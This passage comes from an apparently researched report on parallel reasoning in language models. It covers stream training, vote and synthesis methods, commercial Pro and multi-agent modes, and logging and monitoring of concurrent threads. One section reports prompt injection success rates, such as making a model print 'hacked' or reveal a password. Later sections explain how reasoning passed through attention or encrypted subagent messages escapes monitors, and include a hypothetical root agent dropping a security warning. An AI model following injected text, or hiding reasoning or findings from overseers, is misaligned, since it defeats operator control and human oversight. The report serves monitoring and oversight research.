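Few existing texts have several parts written at once, so Su and colleagues used language models to produce training examples. In one method, a model rewrites an existing question and answer so that the answer begins after the first few words of the question. The answer opens with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'll begin working on this" and continues as more of the question arrives.

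The rewriting model's prompt contains the full question, a reference answer and an instruction not to use anything that hasn't "arrived" yet. A model then checks whether any part of the answer gives away later words, and Su and colleagues discard or redo the examples that fail. For at least one of their datasets, the same model did both the rewriting and the checking. A subtle leak could pass this check. For example, if the answer uses a method that makes sense only because of the last line of the question, the trained model may learn to guess with unjustified confidence.

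The other method has a leading model write the whole table row by row. Later rows can't leak into earlier ones, because they haven't been written yet. Su and colleagues used this method to make 3,864 conversations with ten streams each, then trained the 27-billion-weight model on them. They also report that the model's extra thinking streams made it easier to monitor.

### How much time the streams save

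The main speed test compared two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to solve problems while reading them and the other trained to read first and then answer. Delay is the time from the last token of the question to the first token of the answer.

| Test | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, several streams | Tokens written | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 89.4% | 88.9% | 35% fewer | 28% shorter |
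| MATH-500 | 60.8% | 64.0% | 46% fewer | 42% shorter |
| LogicNLI (logic) | 62.0% | 63.6% | 36% fewer | 19% shorter |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.1% | 74.7% | 65% fewer | 43% shorter |

Accuracy changed little except on MATH-500, where it rose. But the delay never fell by more than the number of tokens did, so much of the gain may come from shorter reasoning and not from reasoning while the question is still arriving. Su and colleagues also emphasize that the number of tokens before the first output drops to zero. That follows almost directly from training the model to start with a stock phrase before the question is finished, and a user learns nothing from that phrase.

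A test with a third stream, which checks the solution while the model is still writing it, is better evidence for parallelism. On LogicNLI, the comparison model solved each problem and then reviewed its work, which took 4,251 tokens. The version with the third stream wrote only 11 percent fewer tokens, but its delay was 41 percent shorter, with almost the same accuracy (65.6 percent compared with 65.2). On MATH-500, the delay fell by 26 percent even though the model wrote slightly more, but Su and colleagues found that the checking stream there mostly corrected the format of answers and rarely their substance.

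These models were small and had little training in the new format. Su and colleagues expect limited benefits for tasks such as writing proofs, where each step depends on the previous one.

### Separate streams and prompt injection

A prompt injection attack places instructions in text the model reads, to get the model to follow them instead of its operator's. In an ordinary chat format, the operator's instructions, the user's text and the model's own words form one sequence. Su and colleagues tested whether putting them in separate streams helps the model resist these attacks. They trained two base models on about 48,000 general instruction examples, once in a single stream and once in several, with no training against attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

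| Goal of the attack | Qwen2.5-7B, one stream | Qwen2.5-7B, several streams | Qwen3-4B, one stream | Qwen3-4B, several streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model print "hacked" (StruQ) | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Make it grant access without the code (TensorTrust) | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Make it reveal a password (Gandalf) | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |

The first two drops are large for a change that involved no safety training, and the models followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. But the answer stream can still attend to every token the attacker writes. Putting the text in a separate stream labels it as the user's but doesn't block it, and over 40 percent of the StruQ attacks still worked. So Su and colleagues go too far when they write that malicious text "structurally cannot override system-level instructions". A mask that hid untrusted text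 from some streams would be a real barrier, and they mention one-way connections of this kind as future work.

### Lanes that learn when to look

LaneRoPE, which Cesa and colleagues at Qualcomm published in May 2026, runs several attempts at the same problem in parallel "lanes", each of which can attend to the others' earlier tokens. The method adds a second rotation to rotary position embedding so that the model can tell the lanes apart. For example, if a token turns by 10 degrees per position and 90 degrees per lane, tokens two positions apart differ by 20 degrees if they are in the same lane, as usual, and by 110 degrees if they are also one lane apart. With a single lane, the model therefore works as it did before.

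Before training, Cesa and colleagues set the model up so that each lane almost ignores the others. Training can then strengthen the connections that help. They tested models on four sets of math problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens and decided each answer by a vote among four attempts. A model with 7 billion weights scored 52.1 percent before training and, after training, 63.0 percent with one lane, 63.9 with two and 64.1 with four.

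Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the training and only about one point from the exchange between lanes. With a 1.5-billion-weight model, extra lanes lowered the score slightly, from 52.4 to 51.3 percent. The exchange cost almost nothing, though, since generation with four lanes took no longer than with one. (Hogwild! did worse than the untrained models in this test, possibly because of the short limit and the different models.)

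### Notes written while an agent waits

*Second Thought*, from August 2026, needs no training. While an agent waits for a tool, four side branches continue from a copy of its reasoning. One checks the agent's assumptions, one recalls earlier instructions, one prepares for likely results and one looks for alternatives. Each branch writes separate notes of up to 25 words, so an interruption spoils only the last note. When the tool's result arrives, the software appends up to five finished notes from each branch to it.

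The agents needed fewer turns in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of agent tasks. The success rate rose clearly in two of them, both on command-line tasks, from 39.3 to 51.7 percent and from 49.4 to 59.6 percent. It didn't change by a statistically significant amount in the other seven. The branches save time, but on software tasks they raised the cost of using the models by 66 to 182 percent.

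### Which exchanges leave a mark in the text

| Design | How information travels | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| Message Passing Language Models | A message to named threads | The message, in both the sender's and the recipient's text |
| *Second Thought* | Notes added to a tool's result | The notes, as part of the agent's input |
| *Multi-Stream LLMs* | Attention to all earlier rows | Each stream's words and their order, but not which words had an effect |
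| LaneRoPE | Attention to the other lanes | Each lane's words, and a mention of another lane only if the model writes one |

A practical advantage of visible messages is that an investigator can delete one and rerun the next step. In *Second Thought*'s test, removing the notes increased the agent's reasoning in its next turn from 196 tokens to 317, so the notes had replaced some of its own thinking.

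But messages are a small part of what threads write. On the 25 × 25 Sudoku, they made up 0.9 percent of the workers' output, and most of the rest was reasoning. A monitor that read only the messages would have had each cell's value but not the reasoning behind it.

The model may still mention information that travels through attention, but these mentions are unreliable. Cesa and colleagues give a training example in which Alice and Bob calculate a phone bill. Each writes that the other has already dealt with the text messages, then leaves the extra minutes to the other. Both end up calculating everything, so a reader who believed these remarks would be wrong about who did what.

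The example comes from a collection that Cesa and colleagues filtered for conversations in which the assistants often mention one another. They trained their best model instead on right and wrong solutions that the original model had written independently. Those solutions never refer to another lane, but training on them can still teach a lane to favor an answer that the other lanes are reaching. The lane's text would then look like an independent solution.

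Threads can also exchange information without readable text. In *Thought Blocks* (2026), one agent sends another a block of keys and values.

The table format in *Multi-Stream LLMs* preserves the order of the tokens, which separate transcripts of Hogwild! threads lose. The order only slightly narrows down what could have influenced a token, since a token in row 100 of a ten-stream table has 990 possible sources. A calculation by Su and colleagues could narrow it further. It compares each token's probability when the model can attend to all streams with its probability when the model can attend only to that token's own stream. If "STOP" has a probability of 60 percent in the first case and 1 percent in the second, it almost certainly depended on another stream. Su and colleagues use the comparison only to give such tokens more weight in one version of the training, but a monitor with access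 to the model could run it on a saved table.

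## Combining threads into one answer, in research systems and commercial products

Most users want a single answer, whether or not the threads exchange information while they run. Aggregation turns the threads' output into that answer. Software can count votes or use a scorer to pick one thread, or the model can read all the threads and write a synthesis.

| Method | What it needs | What it discards | How it can fail |
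|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Answers that software can compare, such as numbers | All the reasoning and every minority answer | Threads share an error, or a correct minority loses |
| Selection | A scorer, such as a set of tests or another model | Every thread but one | The scorer prefers a convincing wrong answer |
| Synthesis | A model with room in its context for all the threads | Whatever the model leaves out | The new answer doesn't follow from the threads |

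### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Voting among several chains can be much more accurate than using a single chain. Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-Think with Confidence*, found that Qwen3-8B solved 68.7 percent of the AIME 2024 problems with one chain and 80.1 percent with a vote among 32. The vote used 20.2 million tokens for the 30 problems, compared with about 0.6 million for the single chain.

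Voting works when the threads make different mistakes. If three independent threads are each right 70 percent of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, all three are right in 34.3 percent of cases and exactly two are right in another 44.1 percent. The majority is therefore right in 78.4 percent of cases.

Now suppose that one problem in five contains a phrase that every thread misreads in the same way, and that each thread solves 87.5 percent of the other problems. A single thread is still right 70 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.875), but the vote gains less:

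| Threads | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 15 | 95.0% | 80.0% |

Adding more threads can't raise the last column above 80 percent. Threads from one model share their weights and usually their prompt, so real votes probably resemble this column more than the independent one. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 threads that misread the same phrase can all give the same answer, and the vote count won't show that they share a mistake.

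On hard problems, voting can be less accurate than using a single thread. If each of five threads is right only 40 percent of the time and all wrong threads give the same answer, the majority is right in just 31.7 percent of cases. If the wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can still win with two votes out of five. The outcome depends on how popular the most common wrong answer is, which is hard to know in advance.

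### Picking one thread or writing something new

Selection can find the correct answer even when most threads are wrong. If each of five independent threads is right 30 percent of the time, at least one is right in 83 percent of cases, and a perfect scorer would pick it. If the wrong threads all gave the same answer, a majority vote would be right in only 16 percent of cases. For code, a good set of tests can come close to a perfect scorer. For an essay or an informal proof, the scorer is often another model, and each extra thread adds another chance that it will give a wrong answer a high score.

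Some methods combine voting with selection. DeepConf, which Al-Khalili and colleagues use for comparison, drops threads in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold, then weights the remaining votes by confidence. This helps only to the extent that more confident threads are more likely to be right, and threads that share a misreading can all be confident.

Synthesis can use each thread's reasoning as well as its answer. Suppose four threads work out how many crates fit in a van. Three calculate from the volume and answer 12, and the fourth includes a weight limit that allows only 10. A vote gives 12. A model that reads all four threads could recognize that the weight limit determines the answer and choose 10. It could also compromise on 11, which no thread supports, or wrongly report that the threads agree. In the Hogwild! experiments, having the model read two independent solutions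 worked better than voting, so the extra information can be worth the risk.

The model does new reasoning when it synthesizes the threads. It may find another solution while reading them, or settle on an answer for reasons it doesn't write down. To check the synthesis, a reader needs access to the threads so they can trace each claim back to one.

*ParaThinker* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to solve problems in two stages. The model first writes several complete attempts in parallel, none of which can attend to the others. Each attempt begins with its own special token, which encourages the attempts to differ. The model then attends to all of them at once and writes the final answer. The software reuses the attempts' KV caches, much as Multiverse does, and a learned marker for each attempt lets the model distinguish tokens at the same position in different attempts.

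In Wen and colleagues' system, unlike in Multiverse, every thread works on the whole problem. They wanted to avoid what they call tunnel vision, in which a poor first step commits a long chain of reasoning to a bad approach. Separate attempts can start differently, although attempts by the same model may still miss the same things.

### Stopping when the vote settles

A vote among complete chains has to wait for the slowest one. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to stop sooner without training the model. At regular intervals, the software interrupts every thread, adds an end-of-reasoning marker followed by the words "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next. If the most common answer stays the same for a set number of these probes, the software stops all the threads and returns that answer. It also drops any thread that disagrees with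 the most common answer at several probes in a row. Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early majorities are often wrong.

Here is how the crate problem might go if three matching majorities end the run and three disagreements in a row end a thread, leaving out the warm-up:

| Probe | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 3 | Thread 4 | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
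| 2 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Dropped | 12 |

The software drops thread 4, the one that had identified the weight limit, after the third probe and stops the others after the fourth. Thread 4 would have lost a complete vote anyway, so dropping it doesn't change the answer. But a person who later looks at the surviving threads will find that they all agree, and the text of thread 4 may break off before the objection is explained. To show that the threads disagreed, a log would have to include dropped threads and the probes that led the software to drop them.

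Zheng and colleagues tested the method on contest problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and averaged the results for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Adaptive self-consistency generates chains one at a time and stops when the majority is statistically secure.

| Method | Accuracy | Critical path | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 64 threads | 22.8% | 31,600 | 945,700 |
| Adaptive self-consistency | 22.8% | 680,000 | 680,000 |
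| Parallel-Probe | 23.3% | 20,300 | 735,300 |

Adaptive self-consistency saves the most tokens, but its critical path is over 21 times as long as that of the ordinary vote, because each chain starts only after the previous one finishes. Parallel-Probe shortened the critical path by 35.8 percent and cut total tokens by 22.2 percent, and with another model it cut total tokens by more than 25.8 percent. There was a lot of waiting to remove, because the 64 threads in the ordinary vote averaged about 14,800 tokens, less than half the length of the longest.

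On average, the answer that eventually won first took the lead only 31 percent of the way through the longest thread. That doesn't mean the software could safely stop there, because an answer can lose the lead and regain it, and nobody knows during the run which answer will win.

For each problem, Zheng and colleagues recorded 128 chains, forcing an answer every 500 tokens, and then simulated each method on samples from this pool. The shared pool makes the comparison between methods fair, but the comparison measures tokens, and a live system would also need time to probe for the intermediate answers.

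### Choosing where to branch

Fork-Think instead reduces computation by starting the threads later. The model first writes 2,048 tokens of a single chain, always choosing the most likely token. The software finds the point in this text where the model was least confident, discards everything after it and generates 32 continuations from there. A majority vote decides the answer.

To measure confidence at position i, the software looks at the k most likely next tokens, with k set to 10:

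$$c_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(x_{ij})$$

If only two tokens are in the running, with probabilities of 99 and 1 percent, the score is 2.3. At 50 percent each it is 0.7, so a low score means that the model could easily have gone another way. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. The lowest score would then mark the point where the model was most certain, which contradicts the text, so this is presumably a misprint.)

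Al-Khalili and colleagues compared Fork-Think with 32 threads that start from the question, using three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Fork-Think used 3 to 30 percent fewer tokens and reduced running time by up to 57 percent. Accuracy rose in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, fell in three and stayed the same in one. The largest drop was on GPQA Diamond, where a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 66.9 to 62.1 percent. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus rose from 62.6 to 66.6 percent.

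Sharing the opening explains only part of the largest saving. With Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, the token counts work out to about 21,000 per thread for the ordinary vote and 14,800 for Fork-Think. The shared opening is at most 2,048 tokens long, so the other 4,000 or so tokens saved must come from shorter continuations. It isn't obvious why the continuations are shorter. For Phi-4 on the same problems, the whole saving was only about 1,000 tokens per thread.

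A late fork also makes errors less independent. If the opening contains a mistake, all 32 continuations inherit it, and voting can't cancel it unless some of them correct it. This might explain the drop on GPQA Diamond, although a single comparison can't establish that. But a reader has to read the opening only once and knows exactly where the threads diverged.

### Parallel modes on sale

Companies that sell parallel reasoning modes disclose much less about how they combine threads than researchers do in papers. When Google released Deep Think to subscribers in August 2025, it said Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before answering. That sounds like synthesis, but the description leaves open how many threads there are and whether they can read one another. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, from July 2025, runs several agents, which Elon Musk described at the launch as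 comparing notes. If that is accurate, the agents communicate before the final answer.

Moonshot was more specific in November 2025 about a "heavy" setting for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model makes eight attempts at once, then reflects on all of them and combines them into one result.

In February 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which a trained scorer chose among 256 independent samples from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it didn't offer this to customers at the time. Its Research feature, also from 2025, uses separate agents rather than threads. A lead agent sends out subagents that search in parallel, each with its own context, and then combines their findings. All four companies have released newer models since, so the current modes may work differently.

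### OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI has sold a Pro mode since December 2024. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* (2024) describes o1 pro mode as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder", which could mean one longer chain of reasoning or several. In an illustration, the user sees a progress bar and a button for details.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* is clearer, describing GPT-5 Pro as the GPT-5 thinking model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning extra parallel computation while the model answers. OpenAI used nearly the same words for GPT-5.5 Pro in that model's system card, in a passage that appears in ConductAtlas' *GPT-5.5 Pro Proxy Safety Evaluation Methodology*. Both descriptions show that Pro is the same model run in a parallel setting, but they don't specify how many threads there are, whether the threads communicate or how their results become one answer.

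Outsiders have guessed at how Pro works. A contributor to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests approximating it by running the ordinary model many times and asking a model to choose the best response. The contributor says an exact copy is impossible because OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers use its models, doesn't expose the reasoning. The method is a plausible way to build such a mode, but the suggestion isn't evidence that OpenAI uses selection.

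The gain over the standard model can be modest. On one benchmark that counted only complete, error-free multi-step analyses, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro passed 31.5 percent of the tasks and the standard GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models, breaking with single top-tier strategy*.

The way threads combine also matters for safety testing. In the passage that ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI writes that it generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could change the risk. Relying on GPT-5.5's results seems reasonable for a model's tone or usual refusals, but it is less safe for dangerous abilities. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 10 percent of single attempts, at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds 57 percent of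 the time, and a good scorer could pick out the success. How well GPT-5.5's results predict Pro's therefore depends on how many threads Pro runs and how it combines them, which OpenAI's descriptions don't specify.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 Pro can now run several agents on different parts of a task, following an update on October 16, 2026. Users can follow the agents' progress in the conversation and open a completed task to see what each agent did. OpenAI doesn't specify in the note how many agents run, how they communicate and merge their results, or whether users see a list of each agent's actions, a summary or the reasoning itself.

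Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what else it finds. To a user this resembles AsyncReasoning, which has a separate thinker and writer, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-6 uses two threads or alternates between thinking and answering.

### Subagents and encrypted messages

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, describes a related feature much more fully. The feature is a test version in the API, available for GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models. A root agent can start subagents, which can start their own. Up to three subagents run at once by default, but that setting has no fixed maximum, and neither does the total number of subagents. Each has its own context, and the agent that starts it decides how much of the earlier conversation to pass on. Agents can message one another, wait for replies,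 give a subagent more work or interrupt it. The root agent then writes the final answer from the subagents' reports.

These are separate agents rather than threads. OpenAI doesn't say in either description that GPT-6 Pro runs on the same system, so the number three, for example, can't be assumed to apply to ChatGPT.

| | Pro setting, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Pro since October 16, 2026 | Multi-agent in the API |
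|---|---|---|---|
| What runs in parallel | The same model, in a form OpenAI doesn't specify | Agents on different parts of a task | Agents with separate contexts |
| Number | Not specified | "Multiple" | Three subagents at once by default |
| Communication | Not specified | Not specified | Messages between agents |
| Merging | Not specified; outsiders guess selection | Not specified | Synthesis by a root agent |
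| What people can see | No raw reasoning through the API, according to outsiders | Progress, and what each agent did | Agents' actions and output text; encrypted messages and reasoning |

The API shows developers which agent started or messaged which, and which tools each agent asked the developer's program to use. But the messages and reasoning are encrypted, and in OpenAI's sample record, so are the instructions that the root gives a new subagent. Developers can't request summaries of the reasoning while the feature is on. When an agent's context gets long, the software automatically condenses it, so the agent may then work from a shortened version of its history.

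In one of OpenAI's examples, three subagents review a code change. One looks for errors, one for security problems and one for missing tests, and the root has instructions to reconcile duplicate or conflicting findings. Suppose the security subagent reports a serious flaw and the root leaves it out, perhaps because the subagent checking for errors called the same lines correct. The example program displays only the root's final answer, so the developer would see no sign of the disagreement. Another example prints the subagents' text under their names, and a developer who did the same might find the warning there. But if the security subagent raised the flaw only in a message to the root, the developer could see in the log that a message was sent but couldn't read it.

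## Keeping a record of concurrent reasoning that a person can follow

A person who reads every thread in full may still be unable to tell what information a thread had when it wrote a given sentence. In this invented example, two threads, Alice and Bob, are planning a trip by train and bus, and Bob corrects Alice midway. The rows don't indicate timing.

| Alice | Bob |
|---|---|
| A1: The train leaves at 9:40 and takes 95 minutes, so it arrives at 11:05. | B1: Buses leave at 11:15, 11:30 and 11:45. |
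| A2: The walk to the bus stop takes 10 minutes. | B2: The train arrives at 11:15, not 11:05. |
| A3: The passenger should take the 11:30 bus. | B3: The bus ride takes 20 minutes. |

Bob is right about the train, so the passenger reaches the stop at 11:25 and the 11:30 bus is the right one. If Alice wrote A3 after the correction, the advice follows from the correction. If A3 came first, the advice is right by luck, because Alice was still working with 11:05. That time puts the passenger at the stop just as the 11:15 bus leaves, and Alice may have picked the next bus to be safe.

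### Which sentence could have influenced which

Computer networks have a similar problem, because machines that exchange messages don't share an exact clock. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined a relation called happens-before to deal with it:

- An earlier event on one machine happens before a later event on the same machine.
- Sending a message happens before receiving it.
- If X happens before Y and Y happens before Z, then X happens before Z.

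Two events are concurrent if these rules don't order them, even if a clock would show that one came first. The relation identifies which events could have influenced another, but not which ones did.

For threads, an event is the writing of a token, and a thread "receives" another's text once it can attend to that text. A1 happens before A3 because Alice wrote both. A1 almost certainly happens before B2 too, since Bob rejects the time that Alice gave. It is unclear whether B2 happens before A3.

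The order within each thread is fixed, but the threads can interleave in many ways. For two threads of three steps and four threads of three steps, the numbers are:

$$\frac{6!}{3!\,3!}=20\qquad\qquad\frac{12!}{3!\,3!\,3!\,3!}=369{,}600$$

Bob's correction has to come after A1, which rules out 4 of the 20 orders. The correction comes before A3 in 12 of the remaining 16 and after it in the other 4. All 16 produce the same two columns of text, so a reader can't tell from the columns alone what influenced the advice. Each sentence is counted here as a single event, but writing a sentence takes many forward passes, and a correction can arrive partway through.

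### What each design has to log

| Design | When one thread's text reaches another | What the log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated branches (Multiverse, ThreadWeaver) | At the join | Each branch's text, and the tags that mark the fork and join |
| Message passing | When the recipient reads a message | Each thread's text, with every receive matched to its send |
| Row-based streams | In the next row | The row number of every token |
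| Shared cache (Hogwild!) | In the next forward pass | The pass in which each token appeared, and what each thread could attend to |

The order of interleaving makes no difference when branches are isolated. If Alice and Bob couldn't read each other's output, B2 couldn't affect A3 in any of the 20 orders.

With message passing, a message can affect the recipient's reasoning only after the recipient reads it. In Liu and colleagues' system, a message waits in an inbox until the recipient writes a receive command. If Bob sent the correction during A2 but Alice didn't read it until after A3, it couldn't have affected the advice. The software inserts the message into the recipient's text at the point where the recipient reads it, so the text records when that happened.

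A thread's text doesn't always show which thread sent a message. In the Sudoku traces, each message starts with the sender's number, as in "From 6: 1". In the 3-SAT trace, the root thread receives only "SAT.", and nothing in its text shows which of its two child threads sent it. The published pseudocode stores each message with its sender's number, so the controller has this information and a log only has to keep it.

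Such a log can get long. On a 9 × 9 Sudoku, each of the 81 threads sends its value to 20 neighbors and the parent, for up to 1,701 deliveries in total. On a 25 × 25 grid, each of the 625 threads has 64 neighbors, and the total can reach 40,625. That is too many to read from start to finish, but a person could pick one doubtful cell and have a program trace its messages backward.

Row-based streams are the simplest to record, as long as the log keeps the row numbers. The software that Su and colleagues describe stores nothing in the cache for an empty cell, so a log copied from the cache alone could lose the gaps. Without row numbers, the "STOP" in their bleach example would be the first entry in its column, and a reader might match it to the first word of the user's message.

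A real run shows how precise this record can be. A user who has asked for an essay interrupts with "Actually wait". The answer stream contains "help" in the same row as "Actually" and is empty in the next row, which contains the user's "wait". The word "wait" can't have caused the pause, because it is in the same row as the pause, but "Actually", which is one row earlier, could have.

Suppose the threads share a cache and the log shows that Bob wrote B2 in passes 25 to 40 and had finished "11:15" by pass 32. Alice wrote A3 in passes 34 to 45 and began "11:30" in pass 39. Alice could therefore use the corrected time before Bob finished the sentence. If the threads had shared only finished sentences, B2 would have reached Alice in pass 41, too late to affect the choice of bus.

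Saving the pass numbers during a Hogwild! run is much easier than recovering them later by counting tokens. Each thread normally writes one token per pass, but counting fails if a thread starts late or pauses, or if the software inserts several tokens at once. Ordinary text also doesn't show where one token ends and the next begins.

Anyone watching a run live needs copies of all the threads taken at the same pass. If the display shows Alice at pass 40 and Bob at pass 20, Alice may seem to answer something that Bob hasn't written yet.

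### What "Alice's idea" refers to

Rodionov and colleagues published a run in which the threads Alice and Bob work out the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. The paragraphs appear to be in the order in which the threads finished them. Bob's third paragraph ends with a plan to check "Alice's idea". Alice's last finished paragraph had wrongly suggested that the root might be n² + (n − 1)², where n is the largest factor. The correct formula, n(n − 3) + 1, first appears in Alice's next paragraph, which may have been partly written by then. Bob could mean either formula, and only the pass numbers would show whether the correct one was available yet.

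The order also affects how strong the threads' agreement is as evidence. Alice's fourth paragraph uses the formula to get 869 and notes that this matches Bob's calculation. The match is weaker than independent confirmation because Bob had already suggested 869 before Alice's third paragraph, so the number was available to Alice during the whole search for the correct formula. The check still has value, since the formula is right and Alice tested it on two smaller cases.

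Unfinished text is more of a problem when steps are long. Rodionov and colleagues normally end a step at a paragraph break, but a block of program code counts as one step until it is complete. Another thread can read half a function and rely on a line that the first thread later contradicts. A person reading a log that records only when each step finished would wrongly conclude that the second thread had read either none of the function or all of it.

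### Abandoned work and missing sources

Threads often drop a task without stating exactly what they are dropping. In one Hogwild! example, Alice answers "no" to the question about redundant work, then notes that Bob is working on the same product and tries a different approach. A program that searched for "yes" answers to find abandoned work would miss this switch.

A useful log would record where each abandoned attempt ended and why, because the reason affects what a reader can conclude. In the 3-SAT searches, a branch that reports failure has ruled out its part of the search. If the controller cancels a branch because another one succeeded, the cancelled branch may have contained a solution too. If the log lists both as "stopped", a reader could mistake an unfinished search for a completed one.

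Summaries can also separate a result from the thread that supplied it. In the fork-join Sudoku trace from Liu and colleagues, thread 22 returns an 8. The parent writes the 8 into row 3, column 4 of the grid and passes the updated grid to the next set of threads, whose prompts don't mention thread 22. If the 8 were wrong, someone investigating a later error would have to go from the later thread's prompt to the parent's text and then to thread 22.

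Respawning makes this harder in the message-passing version. When a Sudoku thread restarts itself to save space, its new prompt needs only the digits that are still possible for its cell. For example, a prompt with the digits 5 and 9 doesn't show which neighbor ruled out the 1. The restarted thread also keeps its old number, so "thread 42" can refer to several different contexts. The log should keep the discarded text and give each restart its own label.

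It can be similarly unclear where the final answer in Hogwild! came from. When time runs out, the software adds the start of a sentence presenting the answer as the result of "all my previous attempts", and the model completes it with access to both threads' text. Here "my" refers to both Alice and Bob. Someone who read only this conclusion wouldn't know that 869 first came from Bob, or that the software wrote the words leading up to it.

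### Replaying a shared-cache run

A detailed enough log should make it possible to replay a shared-cache run. The model's weights are fixed, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on which tokens the thread can attend to, where they appear in its view, and what the model computed for them earlier. Software could feed the recorded tokens back to the model in their original order, with a mask that lets each one attend to the same tokens as in the original run. It wouldn't need to repeat the random sampling, because the log already contains the chosen tokens.

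Rodionov and colleagues describe most of such a log, mainly as a way to train models on Hogwild! runs. For each thread, pass and cache block, the log stores two whole numbers, the distance from the thread's newest token to the start of the block and the number of tokens in the block. With n threads, t passes and one extra block for the prompt and shared history, it holds 2tn(n + 1) numbers. Two threads running for 16,384 passes need 196,608 numbers. At four bytes each, these take up less than 0.8 megabytes, which is less than the KV cache of Llama-3-70B uses for three tokens.

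Rodionov and colleagues suggest that the same log could restore a run after a hardware failure, but they don't report testing this. Several details could make a replay go wrong:

- If two threads finish a paragraph in the same pass, the counts don't show which paragraph the software placed first in the shared history. The log has to keep that order too.
- The software adds names, step numbers and questions to the text. The log has to mark these and record when they entered the cache, along with any text that the software later hid, such as AsyncReasoning's question about whether the thoughts are sufficient.
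- The replay needs the same weights and the same rules for attention and position.

Even with a complete log, a replay may not reproduce the original run's numbers exactly. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The Hogwild! code divides the cache among the GPU's processors and then combines their partial results. A replay that handles many passes at once would add the numbers in a different order.

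If the model chose its tokens again, a slight shift in the probabilities could change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, and the text after that point could differ. Replaying the recorded tokens keeps the text the same even if the probabilities shift slightly.

The software could also test the log by saving the probability of each token it picks during the original run, then comparing it with the probability in the replay. A change from 62 to 61 percent would probably be rounding, but a change from 62 to 3 percent would mean that the log is missing something, the setup has changed, or the original cache was corrupted, as happened in the Multiverse engine.

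A successful replay still shows only what Alice could have used. To find out whether the correction affected A3, an investigator could rerun A3 with B2 hidden, much as they could rerun it with a message deleted. But the rerun has to hide all of B2, starting with its first token, and recompute everything Alice wrote after B2 began, because her stored values may already reflect the correction.

### How well readers follow interleaved text

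Neither Rodionov and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested whether a person or a model can work out from a trace what information each thread had. The closest evidence is that GPT-4o and human raters agreed only weakly on how well Hogwild! threads collaborated. Rodionov and colleagues had warned GPT-4o that text resembling a conversation might be unrelated monologues, and they averaged three ratings for each run. But the raters were grading collaboration, so the result doesn't show how often readers get the order of events wrong.

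A better way to present the text may be to join tokens into readable segments, since a single token can be a fragment of a word. Su and colleagues did this before checking their training data for leaked words. For the check, they gave a language model only the part of the question that had arrived and the answer so far, and asked whether the next piece depended on anything later.

A viewer for people could work the same way. The reader would select a sentence and see only the text its thread could attend to at that point, with anything that arrived during the sentence marked separately. For A3, the viewer would show A1, A2, B1 and the beginning of B2, "The train arrives at 11:15". The reader could tell immediately that Alice had the right time before choosing the bus. In a long run, though, the view could contain thousands of tokens from each thread, and the reader would still have to work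 out which mattered.

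## Monitoring concurrent reasoning and testing whether the monitor works

A monitor with a complete log can see what each thread had access to but still miss what matters. Most evidence about monitors comes from single chains of thought. The only direct evidence on parallel reasoning seems to be one small test that Su and colleagues ran on their ten-stream models.

### Legibility, coverage and faithfulness

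*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores reasoning text on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text. Coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the model's answer. A separate property, faithfulness, is whether the text reflects how the model actually reached the answer. Researchers can't measure faithfulness directly, because they can't yet read a network's internal computation as a line of reasoning.

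Suppose a model has to decide whether 221 is prime. If it writes only "221 isn't prime", the text is legible but has no coverage. If it tries one prime after another and finds 13 × 17, but writes all this in a code that looks like random letters, the text has complete coverage but is illegible. The same divisions written in plain English would be legible and have complete coverage. The text would still be unfaithful if the model had recalled the factors at once and written the divisions afterwards.

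With several threads, the scores depend on what the monitor reads. In the bus example, Alice recommends the 11:30 bus, but only Bob's text contains the timetable. Alice's text alone is legible but lacks coverage. Adding Bob's text restores coverage, but a log that alternates between the two threads token by token would be nearly illegible.

### How well monitors do on single chains

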